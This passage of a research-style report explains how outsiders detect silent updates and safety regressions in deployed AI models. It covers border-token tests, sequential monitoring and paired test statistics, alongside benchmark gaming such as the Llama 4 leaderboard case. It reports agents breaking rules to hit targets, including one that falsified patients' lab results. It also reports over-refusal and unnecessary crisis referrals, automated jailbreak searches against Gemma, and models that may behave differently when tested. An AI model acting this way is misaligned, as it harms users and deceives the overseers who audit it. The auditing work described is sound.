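The method also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The model gives each possible token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

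pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T magnifies the differences between scores, so at low temperatures the leading token wins almost every time.

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need about 160,000 answers to see a difference of two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a tester could detect from a few answers. But if one token had started a full point ahead, at that lower temperature it would have been chosen practically every time both before and after the update, so the tester would not have noticed the change.

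The researchers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how far an update moves the probabilities, and the noise is the randomness of sampling. When only two tokens matter, their formula reduces to

SNR² = d² × p(1 − p) / T²,

where p is the probability of one token and d measures how strongly the update shifts the gap between the two scores. For tied tokens, p(1 − p) is always ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. With d = 1, it is 25 at a temperature of 0.1 and 100 at 0.05. For tokens one point apart, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls from about 0.005 to less than a millionth. The researchers prove the same split for any number of tokens. For small changes, the number of answers a tester needs is inversely proportional to this ratio, so halving the temperature cuts it to a quarter.

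Exact ties are common in practice, even though scores can take any value and so should almost never tie. The researchers attribute the ties to rounding and small fluctuations between batches.

B3IT works in two stages:

1. **Finding the prompts.** The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. If two tokens are tied, three tries will reveal it 75% of the time. The tester then sends each of the chosen prompts 50 more times and records the answers as a reference.
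2. **Checking for changes.** Later, the tester sends the same prompts again. If a token that used to appear has vanished, or a new one has appeared, the model has probably changed.

Suppose a prompt used to produce each of two tokens half the time, and ten new requests all produce the same one. If the model had not changed, the chance of ten identical answers would be 2 × (½)¹⁰ = 2/1024, or about 0.2%. With only three requests, the chance would be 25%, far too high to justify an alarm. B3IT can use just three requests per prompt because it combines the results from five prompts. If the prompts behave independently, the chance that all five would give three identical answers is (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%.

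In tests on nine small open models, B3IT detected model changes with an accuracy of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, scored 0.61 at about the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning.

The researchers then looked for border prompts on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In an earlier trial, they had monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, made on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

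The researchers left out expensive endpoints, so the results may not carry over to the most capable models. B3IT needs the first token a model produces, so it can fail on models that reason before answering if the service hides the reasoning. It failed on two Amazon endpoints for this reason. The trial also counted a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days, so it would not have counted an episode like the Grok update of July 2025, which was live for 16 hours.

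### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for a single test can produce too many false alarms when the test runs every hour. At a rate of 1%, an hourly monitor would raise about seven false alarms in a 30-day month (720 tests) on a model that never changed, and the chance of a month without any would be less than one in a thousand. Somebody watching 189 endpoints would get about 1,360 false alarms a month and would soon stop investigating them.

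The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at 1%, the tester could divide that 1% among the 720 tests, giving each a false alarm rate of about 0.0014%. Small changes would then be much harder to detect. The 12-standard-deviation rule used for log probability tracking is similarly strict. Because that method compares neighbouring days, it could also miss a change that a company phased in over several weeks.

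Another remedy is to add up the evidence over time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with an imaginary bet. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the current model's answers will differ from the original's in a particular way. A separate program scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. If b is the score of the original model's answer to a prompt and b′ the score of the current model's, the tester's wealth becomes

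Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Here φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier rounds how the two sets of scores differ. The number ε is a tolerance that the tester can set above zero to ignore small changes.

If the model hasn't changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a tester who starts with a wealth of 1 then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many rounds they play. The tester can check every hour for years and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. The alarm comes after 26 rounds if a change lets the wealth grow by 20% a round, and after 233 rounds if it grows by 2%.

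Richter and colleagues tried this on three models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, with a false alarm rate below 5%. However, the tester needs the original model's answer to every new prompt, and so has to collect many answers before the developer retires that version.

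*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) describes a public monitoring service that uses the same kind of accumulated evidence. Every few hours, the service sends 800 short requests to each endpoint and compares the answers with a fixed baseline. In trials, it detected a different model, a new version, quantization and new serving software at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6.

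On live endpoints, results for a single model, Kimi K2, varied widely between hosts. The version served by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable in November 2025, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's version triggered an alarm. DeepInfra is unlikely to have been replacing the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues point out that some hosts spread requests over different kinds of hardware, so their answers are always somewhat unstable. A monitor can't easily spot a deliberate update on such an endpoint.

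### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

A model's answers can also get worse without its developer meaning to change the model. In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model and says the company never lowers quality to cope with demand.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine adjustment on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The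 third came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a hidden bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the hardware). The bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token.

Anthropic's own checks missed these faults for weeks. The company said that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer misses the fault. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company published its explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. The company also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers.

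An outside monitor might not have done much better at first. If only a fraction of requests goes to a faulty server, the distance used in Model Equality Testing shrinks with the square of that fraction. At 16%, the distance would be about 2.6% of its value with every request affected, and at 0.8% it would be practically zero. Misdirected users also tended to stay on the wrong servers, so one tester might have seen a large change while another saw nothing. A monitor would therefore have needed several accounts. Checking through Amazon Bedrock would have helped even less, since the first fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

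Anthropic's account concerns the quality of answers and reports no harm to safeguards. But testers who ran a safety test on the correct servers would have learned little about the answers from the wrong ones.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. In December 2025 the service run by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to detect whether a company that resells access to other firms' models has secretly substituted a different one. In the test, a model chooses from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. This takes 250 requests, which cost less than five cents. With some models, a minor change to the settings triggered the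 alarm even though the model was the same.

If a tester suspects that a company has swapped one known model for another, fingerprinting can help identify the new one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method based on the fact that models asked for a random number produce some numbers more often than others. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, another method, LLMmap, can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. But these methods compare a model's answers with those of models the tester already has on file, so they are less useful when a developer has retrained its own model and released the result only under the old name.

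The strength of an alarm also doesn't reliably show how large the change was. B3IT is so sensitive that one step of fine-tuning can make a tied pair of answers collapse to one, and a larger change may have no greater effect. The distance measured in Model Equality Testing is more informative, but Gao and colleagues found that it explained only about 39% of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed.

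An alarm from these tests doesn't show whether the model has become less safe, because better safety training would trigger it as readily as worse training. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the safeguards are intact, because the test prompts are harmless. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses does nothing when the prompt is the letter "x", so a developer could switch it off without affecting the results. The tests also run on APIs, so they can't detect an edit to a system prompt that exists only in the chatbot app. They all assume that the provider doesn't recognize the test prompts and give them special treatment.

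Such a test is best used as a trigger for full safety tests. A hospital could check its chatbot's API every hour for a few dollars a year and pay for the full tests when an alarm persists. It would also need to run the full tests on a regular schedule to catch changes in the filters.

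## How can outsiders tell whether a change weakened safety?

To tell whether an update made a system less safe, testers have to compare how it handled safety-related prompts before and after. A measurable loss of safe behaviour from one version to the next is called a safety regression. Detecting one requires a baseline, a record of how the old version answered. Some updates are unannounced, so testers need to record answers routinely. Testing an old snapshot of the model afterwards is a weaker substitute, because the filters around it may have changed.

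### Designing a before-and-after test

Testers should give the old and new versions the same fixed set of prompts or scenarios, through the same product interface and with the same settings. Otherwise a difference in the results could come from the test instead of the update. They should keep part of the set private, because a developer could tune its model to published prompts.

Each prompt needs several runs, since a model that usually refuses a request may sometimes grant it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to get help. It ran 15 opening messages, written at three levels of severity, ten times each, for a total of 150 conversations per chatbot.

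Human experts are expensive, so testers often use another language model to judge the answers. They need to use the same judge for both versions. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, the judge will flag about 2.8% of them all (0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%). If the testers then switch to a judge that wrongly flags 4% of safe answers, the flagged share roughly doubles, to about 5.7%, even though the model hasn't changed.

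When the same judge rates both versions, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 0.90 − 0.01, or 0.89, so the judge's errors shrink a real difference slightly but don't create a false one. This holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions' answers, and an update that changes the model's style could change the judge's accuracy. Testers should compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings on a sample from each version. The suicide study did this for its chatbots, using a human coder's verdicts as the standard.

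AI judges agree more often on whether an answer is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a small Llama model as judge and had a larger one recheck 52 answers. The two agreed on refusals 96% of the time, but the larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the small one had labeled harmful. Their agreement on harm was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because Mitra chose answers with high harm scores, which left few that both models could label harmless.

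Testers should also report each category of harm separately. An average would have hidden that GPT-5.3 Instant did better than its predecessor on nonviolent illicit behaviour but worse on sexual content.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version gives safe answers 98% of the time, and testers want to notice if the new one drops to 95%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real drop. If each version gets its own independent prompts, the number needed per version is

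n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two safe-response rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen 5% and 80%. The term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671, the squared difference is 0.0009, and n comes to about 585. Smaller drops are much harder to detect. A drop from 98% to 97% would take about 3,800 prompts per version.

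Testers can manage with fewer if they give both versions the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts that only the new version fails and c the number that only the old version fails. The test statistic, known as McNemar's test, is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that out of 600 prompts, 8 defeat both versions, 22 defeat only the new one and 4 defeat only the old one. The old version then fails 12 prompts (2%) and the new one 30 (5%). The paired test gives 18/√26, or about 3.5. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give only 2.8. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions, and these cancel out. To plan a paired test, testers can replace the term in square brackets with the share of prompts on which the versions disagree. Here that is 26 in 600,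 so about 380 prompts would be enough.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4.20 broke rules in 62.8% of its runs (95% interval 49–76%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8% (30–58%). Although these intervals overlap, Grok was clearly worse on this test, because the difference when runs are paired by scenario is 19.1 points, with an interval of 5.2 to 32.9.

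Testers learn more from new prompts than from repeated runs of the same ones, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Sixty prompts with ten runs each produce 600 answers, but if answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 600 provide only as much information as 600/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 109, independent answers. Splitting a battery into categories also makes the results for each category less precise. With 600 prompts in ten equal categories and no pairing, testers could reliably detect a drop within one category only if it went from 98% to about 84%. If they tested all ten at the 5% level, they would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

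A system can pass every test and still sometimes fail. A model that gave a dangerous answer once in every thousand tries would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of giving none in 3,000 independent trials. So 3,000 clean trials rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.1%. If the product received a million such requests a day, a 0.1% rate could mean a thousand dangerous answers. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Li and colleagues saw no violations by Claude Opus 4.7 in 80 runs, but the runs covered only 40 scenarios. Using a slightly stricter formula, they calculated that the true rate per scenario could be as high as 8.8%.

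### Refusals and harm

Testers need to score harmful and harmless requests separately, because a total count of refusals can hide a loss of safety. For example, in a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the old version might refuse 490 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, while the new version refuses 460 and 80. Both refuse 54% overall, but the new version answers 40 harmful requests instead of 10, and it is less useful because it refuses more harmless ones.

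*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts a model declines) and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer) in 21 models with public weights. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% on both. The correlation compares different models, so a developer retraining a single model may still have to trade one kind of error for the other. But an outsider can't tell from a change in refusal rate alone whether a model has become safer or more dangerous.

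Al Hasan and Biswas also found that two judge models from different families gave similar figures for over-refusal but substantially different figures for harmful compliance. Refusal counts are attractive partly because they are easy to reproduce.

A model can also answer a harmful request without causing harm, for example by giving safe general information. In the first version of the Gemma paper, Mitra counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version counts only answers that the judge also rates as harmful, which lowered the success rate against Gemma 3 from 68.7% to 33.7%. Across the four generations, the old method overstated the success rate by a factor of two to three. For attacks developed on one generation and replayed on another, it overstated the rate by a factor of 6 to 16.

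### Long conversations

Many safety tests send one prompt and score one answer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) instead tested three models with public weights from OpenAI, Meta and Google over many turns. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply.

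The models' first replies were safe 85–100% of the time. By the sixth reply the rate had dropped to 38–61%, and by the fifty-first to 15–44%. In the longer conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe over time while the model's replies kept getting worse, so more dangerous messages alone don't explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, though they acknowledge that the classifier may have missed harmful intent in innocent-looking follow-up questions. The study used only two opening prompts, one about specialized medical advice and one about weapons, and no human checked the classifier's labels, so the exact rates may not apply to other topics. But the decline appeared in every combination of model and prompt.

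Long conversations would be riskier even if a model never weakened, because each reply is another chance to fail. If every reply had an independent 98% chance of being safe, a conversation with 51 replies would have only a 36% chance of being safe throughout. An update that lowers that 98% chance slightly could have a large effect on people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Comparing two versions over a long conversation is difficult because the conversations diverge as soon as the versions answer differently. A fixed script of user messages may stop fitting the replies, and a simulated user will send different messages to each version. Testers can at least keep the simulated user's model and instructions constant and compare many conversations of the same length.

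Some changes in a model's behavior take weeks to appear. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 asked users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks of use. According to the paper, tests with fixed prompts miss this kind of drift, and averages from the first week can hide it. Testers could also mistake drift caused by chat history for the effect of an update if they ran the baseline on a new account and the comparison on the same account a month later.

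### The product surface

A test can assess only the safeguards that are active in the interface testers use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and for Claude the figure was one in three. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

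Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* mentions that the company's election safeguards include banners. These appear in the app beside the model's answer, so a program that calls the API doesn't receive them. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong answer, and if the web results were as poor as the nonprofit says, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate.

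Testers can answer such objections by sending the same prompts through both the API and the consumer chatbot and reporting the results separately. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an early attempt. After testing models through their APIs, its journalists put six questions to the free consumer versions of four chatbots. Six questions can be enough to reveal a broken promise, but they are far too few to estimate an error rate or compare a chatbot with its API.

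### What comparisons between releases have found

Three studies have compared successive releases with the same kind of test. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models that accept images and then their four successors. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts to try to get help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half used text alone and half included an image. People who didn't know which model they were rating scored every answer for harm. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded.

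| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o overall only because of the prompts with images, so a text-only test would have suggested a slight improvement. However, these figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives much lower attack success rates for the older GPT and Claude models. It reports that only 4.3% of text-only attacks succeeded against GPT-4o. If that figure is right, GPT-5 was much worse on text as well. Both sets of figures show GPT and Claude becoming more vulnerable overall.

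The change of raters between phases is another weakness. Seventeen people rated the first four models and twelve rated the successors. In the paper's statistical model, comparisons between the two phases are three to four times less precise than comparisons within the first, probably because different people did the rating. Part of the apparent change could reflect stricter or more lenient raters. Ford and colleagues could have reduced this problem by having the second group re-rate a sample of the older answers.

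ODCV-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests whether AI agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, rewrote the other 25 patients' lab results so that they would qualify. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to meet the target and one that only creates pressure to do so. Four language models judged the runs, and none judged its own.

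The researchers compared nine models with predecessors from the same product families. The violation rate fell in five and rose in four.

| Older and newer model | Violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
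| Kimi K2-0905 → K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM-4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| Minimax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
| Qwen 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are large enough to rule out chance, so the count of five against four is weak evidence of whether models are generally improving. Violations by GLM, Minimax and Gemini were clearly less severe than those by their predecessors, though the drop in their frequency could be due to chance.

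Small differences in a scenario can matter more than the choice of model. The agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when analysing data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% of runs on a nearly identical task for a grant renewal. A test battery with only one of these scenarios could be very misleading. The scenarios are also artificial, so the rates don't show how often agents misbehave at real companies.

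Mitra's study covers four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models with public weights. A program started from 400 harmful requests and varied their wording, disguise and strategy over 200 rounds, keeping what worked best against each model. Attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The models' weaknesses also changed. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4, but misinformation attacks still succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma 4.

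Mitra ran the search three times per model. Every run against Gemma 3 found more successful attacks than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With so few runs, the lowest p-value a standard test can give is 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. An earlier version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra traced to a programming error and withdrew.

The paper's data suggest that a fixed benchmark would have detected Gemma 3's regression, although the paper argues the opposite. When Mitra sent the 400 original requests unmodified, the success rate was 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 11.3% for Gemma 3, a gap of about three standard errors. But this test greatly understated what a determined attacker could achieve, and attacks developed against other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5–6.7% of the time. Testers who reuse old attacks should therefore also search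 for new ones after each update.

All three studies compare separately named releases, and some of the newer models are much larger than the ones they replaced. The studies show that a newer model isn't always safer, but they don't show how often a silent update weakens a safeguard.

### Following one product over time

Researchers have to test the same product repeatedly to learn about silent updates. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They combined 573 questions with 22 variations in wording and format to make more than 12,000 prompts. Some answers depended on events, while others should have stayed the same throughout the campaign. If an answer of the second kind changed, the cause was more likely to be the model than the news.

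The researchers found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts in answers about an election. Some coincided with updates developers had announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. A changed answer about an election isn't necessarily less safe, but the same schedule of daily questions would work for a set of safety prompts.

In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's safety before and after OpenAI launched a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version, launched on 18 August, is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts from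 25 August to 28 September.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports on more than 4,000 prompts. They included 390 different messages about mental health, and before the test three psychiatrists identified 201 of these that called for a crisis resource. Among answers to these 201 messages, the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Hotline results varied widely by topic.

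| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The institute's summary emphasizes that after the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. That figure covers referrals to any crisis resource, including a doctor or therapist, and the miss rate rose only from 23% to 26%. With 201 prompts, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The drop in hotline referrals is more likely to be real, since it is about 2.2 standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. The institute's psychiatrists also judged much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT still refused all romantic and sexual roleplay.

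ChatGPT also gave unnecessary referrals. It offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though the experts had decided that none of them needed one. Like over-refusal, this is excessive caution, and the institute warns that teenagers may stop reading referrals that appear too often.

The test in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* can't show that the teen settings caused the changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model in the same weeks, as the institute acknowledges. The institute could have separated the two explanations by running the same tests on adult accounts in both periods, since a change in the model would probably have affected those too. It also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. The institute discloses on the assessment page that it receives money from the AI industry, including makers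 of products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work. One disagreement was about alerts to parents. The institute's testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. After reading a draft of the report, OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated its help page to say so. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and the institute stood by its conclusion. It did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of crisis conversations, and these arrived faster after the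 launch than before it.

The testers also posed as 13-year-olds on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. OpenAI says it can estimate users' ages and move minors to the teen version automatically. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched the account. A before-and-after test on teen accounts would not measure how well ChatGPT protects a teenager who signed up as an adult.

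## Can a developer treat the auditor differently from the public?

A safety test describes only the system that answered the tester, and the public may get something different. A developer can submit a special version for testing, recognize test traffic and handle it differently, or tune a model to a test if it knows the prompts. The model itself may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if the developer never intended that.

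Auditors need different checks to detect a special version served only to them and a model tuned to known test prompts. A tester who buys access anonymously will probably avoid the special version. But anonymity doesn't help against tuning, because a tuned model gives the same good answers to those prompts whoever sends them.

### The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard

On LMArena's public leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, in a launch text that Willison reproduces. Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

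LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customized the experimental version to appeal to human voters and "should have made it clearer". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal.

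Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta denied cheating, but Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

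The episode shows that a developer can get a good score with a version that differs from the one it releases. It doesn't show that Meta did this in a safety test, since the leaderboard measures what voters like. Outsiders noticed the difference within days because the version's name was public. If a developer sent a special version privately to a safety evaluator, outsiders would have much less evidence of it.

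### Choosing the best of 27 variants

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard.

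A model's score depends partly on luck, because it varies with the voters and opponents the model happens to get. If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

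In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the margins of error of those two scores overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the bias comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. LMArena's stronger argument is that new votes keep arriving after release and gradually reduce the effect of luck. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested much larger gains, but LMArena notes that their size depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

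LMArena also said that any developer could test several variants and that it published scores only for models the developer released. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the problem of unpublished scores. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, the leaderboard's May 2025 policy labels the released model's score "provisional" until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased variant, and LMArena shares that variant's results with them privately.

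The same bias could affect a safety test. If a developer asks an evaluator to test ten versions of a model and publishes the best result, the public should expect the released model to do somewhat worse than that result. The evaluator can prevent this by reporting how many versions it tested, or by testing the chosen one again with new prompts.

### Tuning to a known test

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from training on data that resembles a test. They fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts modelled on the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show an equal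 gain on the leaderboard. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve a lot on one test without becoming much better in general.

Training on a published set of harmful requests may also teach a model to handle similar requests, so a developer that does this isn't necessarily cheating. Testers can check whether the training carried over by keeping some prompts private. Suppose an update raises the rate of safe answers from 94% to 99% on published prompts but leaves it at 94% on private prompts of the same kind and difficulty. The update then probably taught the model little beyond how to answer the published prompts. If both rates rise to 99%, the model has improved, at least on requests of that kind.

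### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen is a proven case of a manufacturer recognizing a test. Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Officials tested cars, including used ones, on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds, and no rule required them to test passenger cars on the road.

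For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, in cities and over hills in California. They rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner, so the manufacturers had no chance to prepare them. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The remaining car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so a diesel car could evidently meet it outside a laboratory.

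The two dirtiest cars were also tested on a dynamometer at California's certification laboratory, where they emitted only 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.043. A broken emission control would probably have raised emissions in the laboratory too. Cold engines pollute more, but they couldn't explain the higher emissions on the road, because the road tests started with warm engines.

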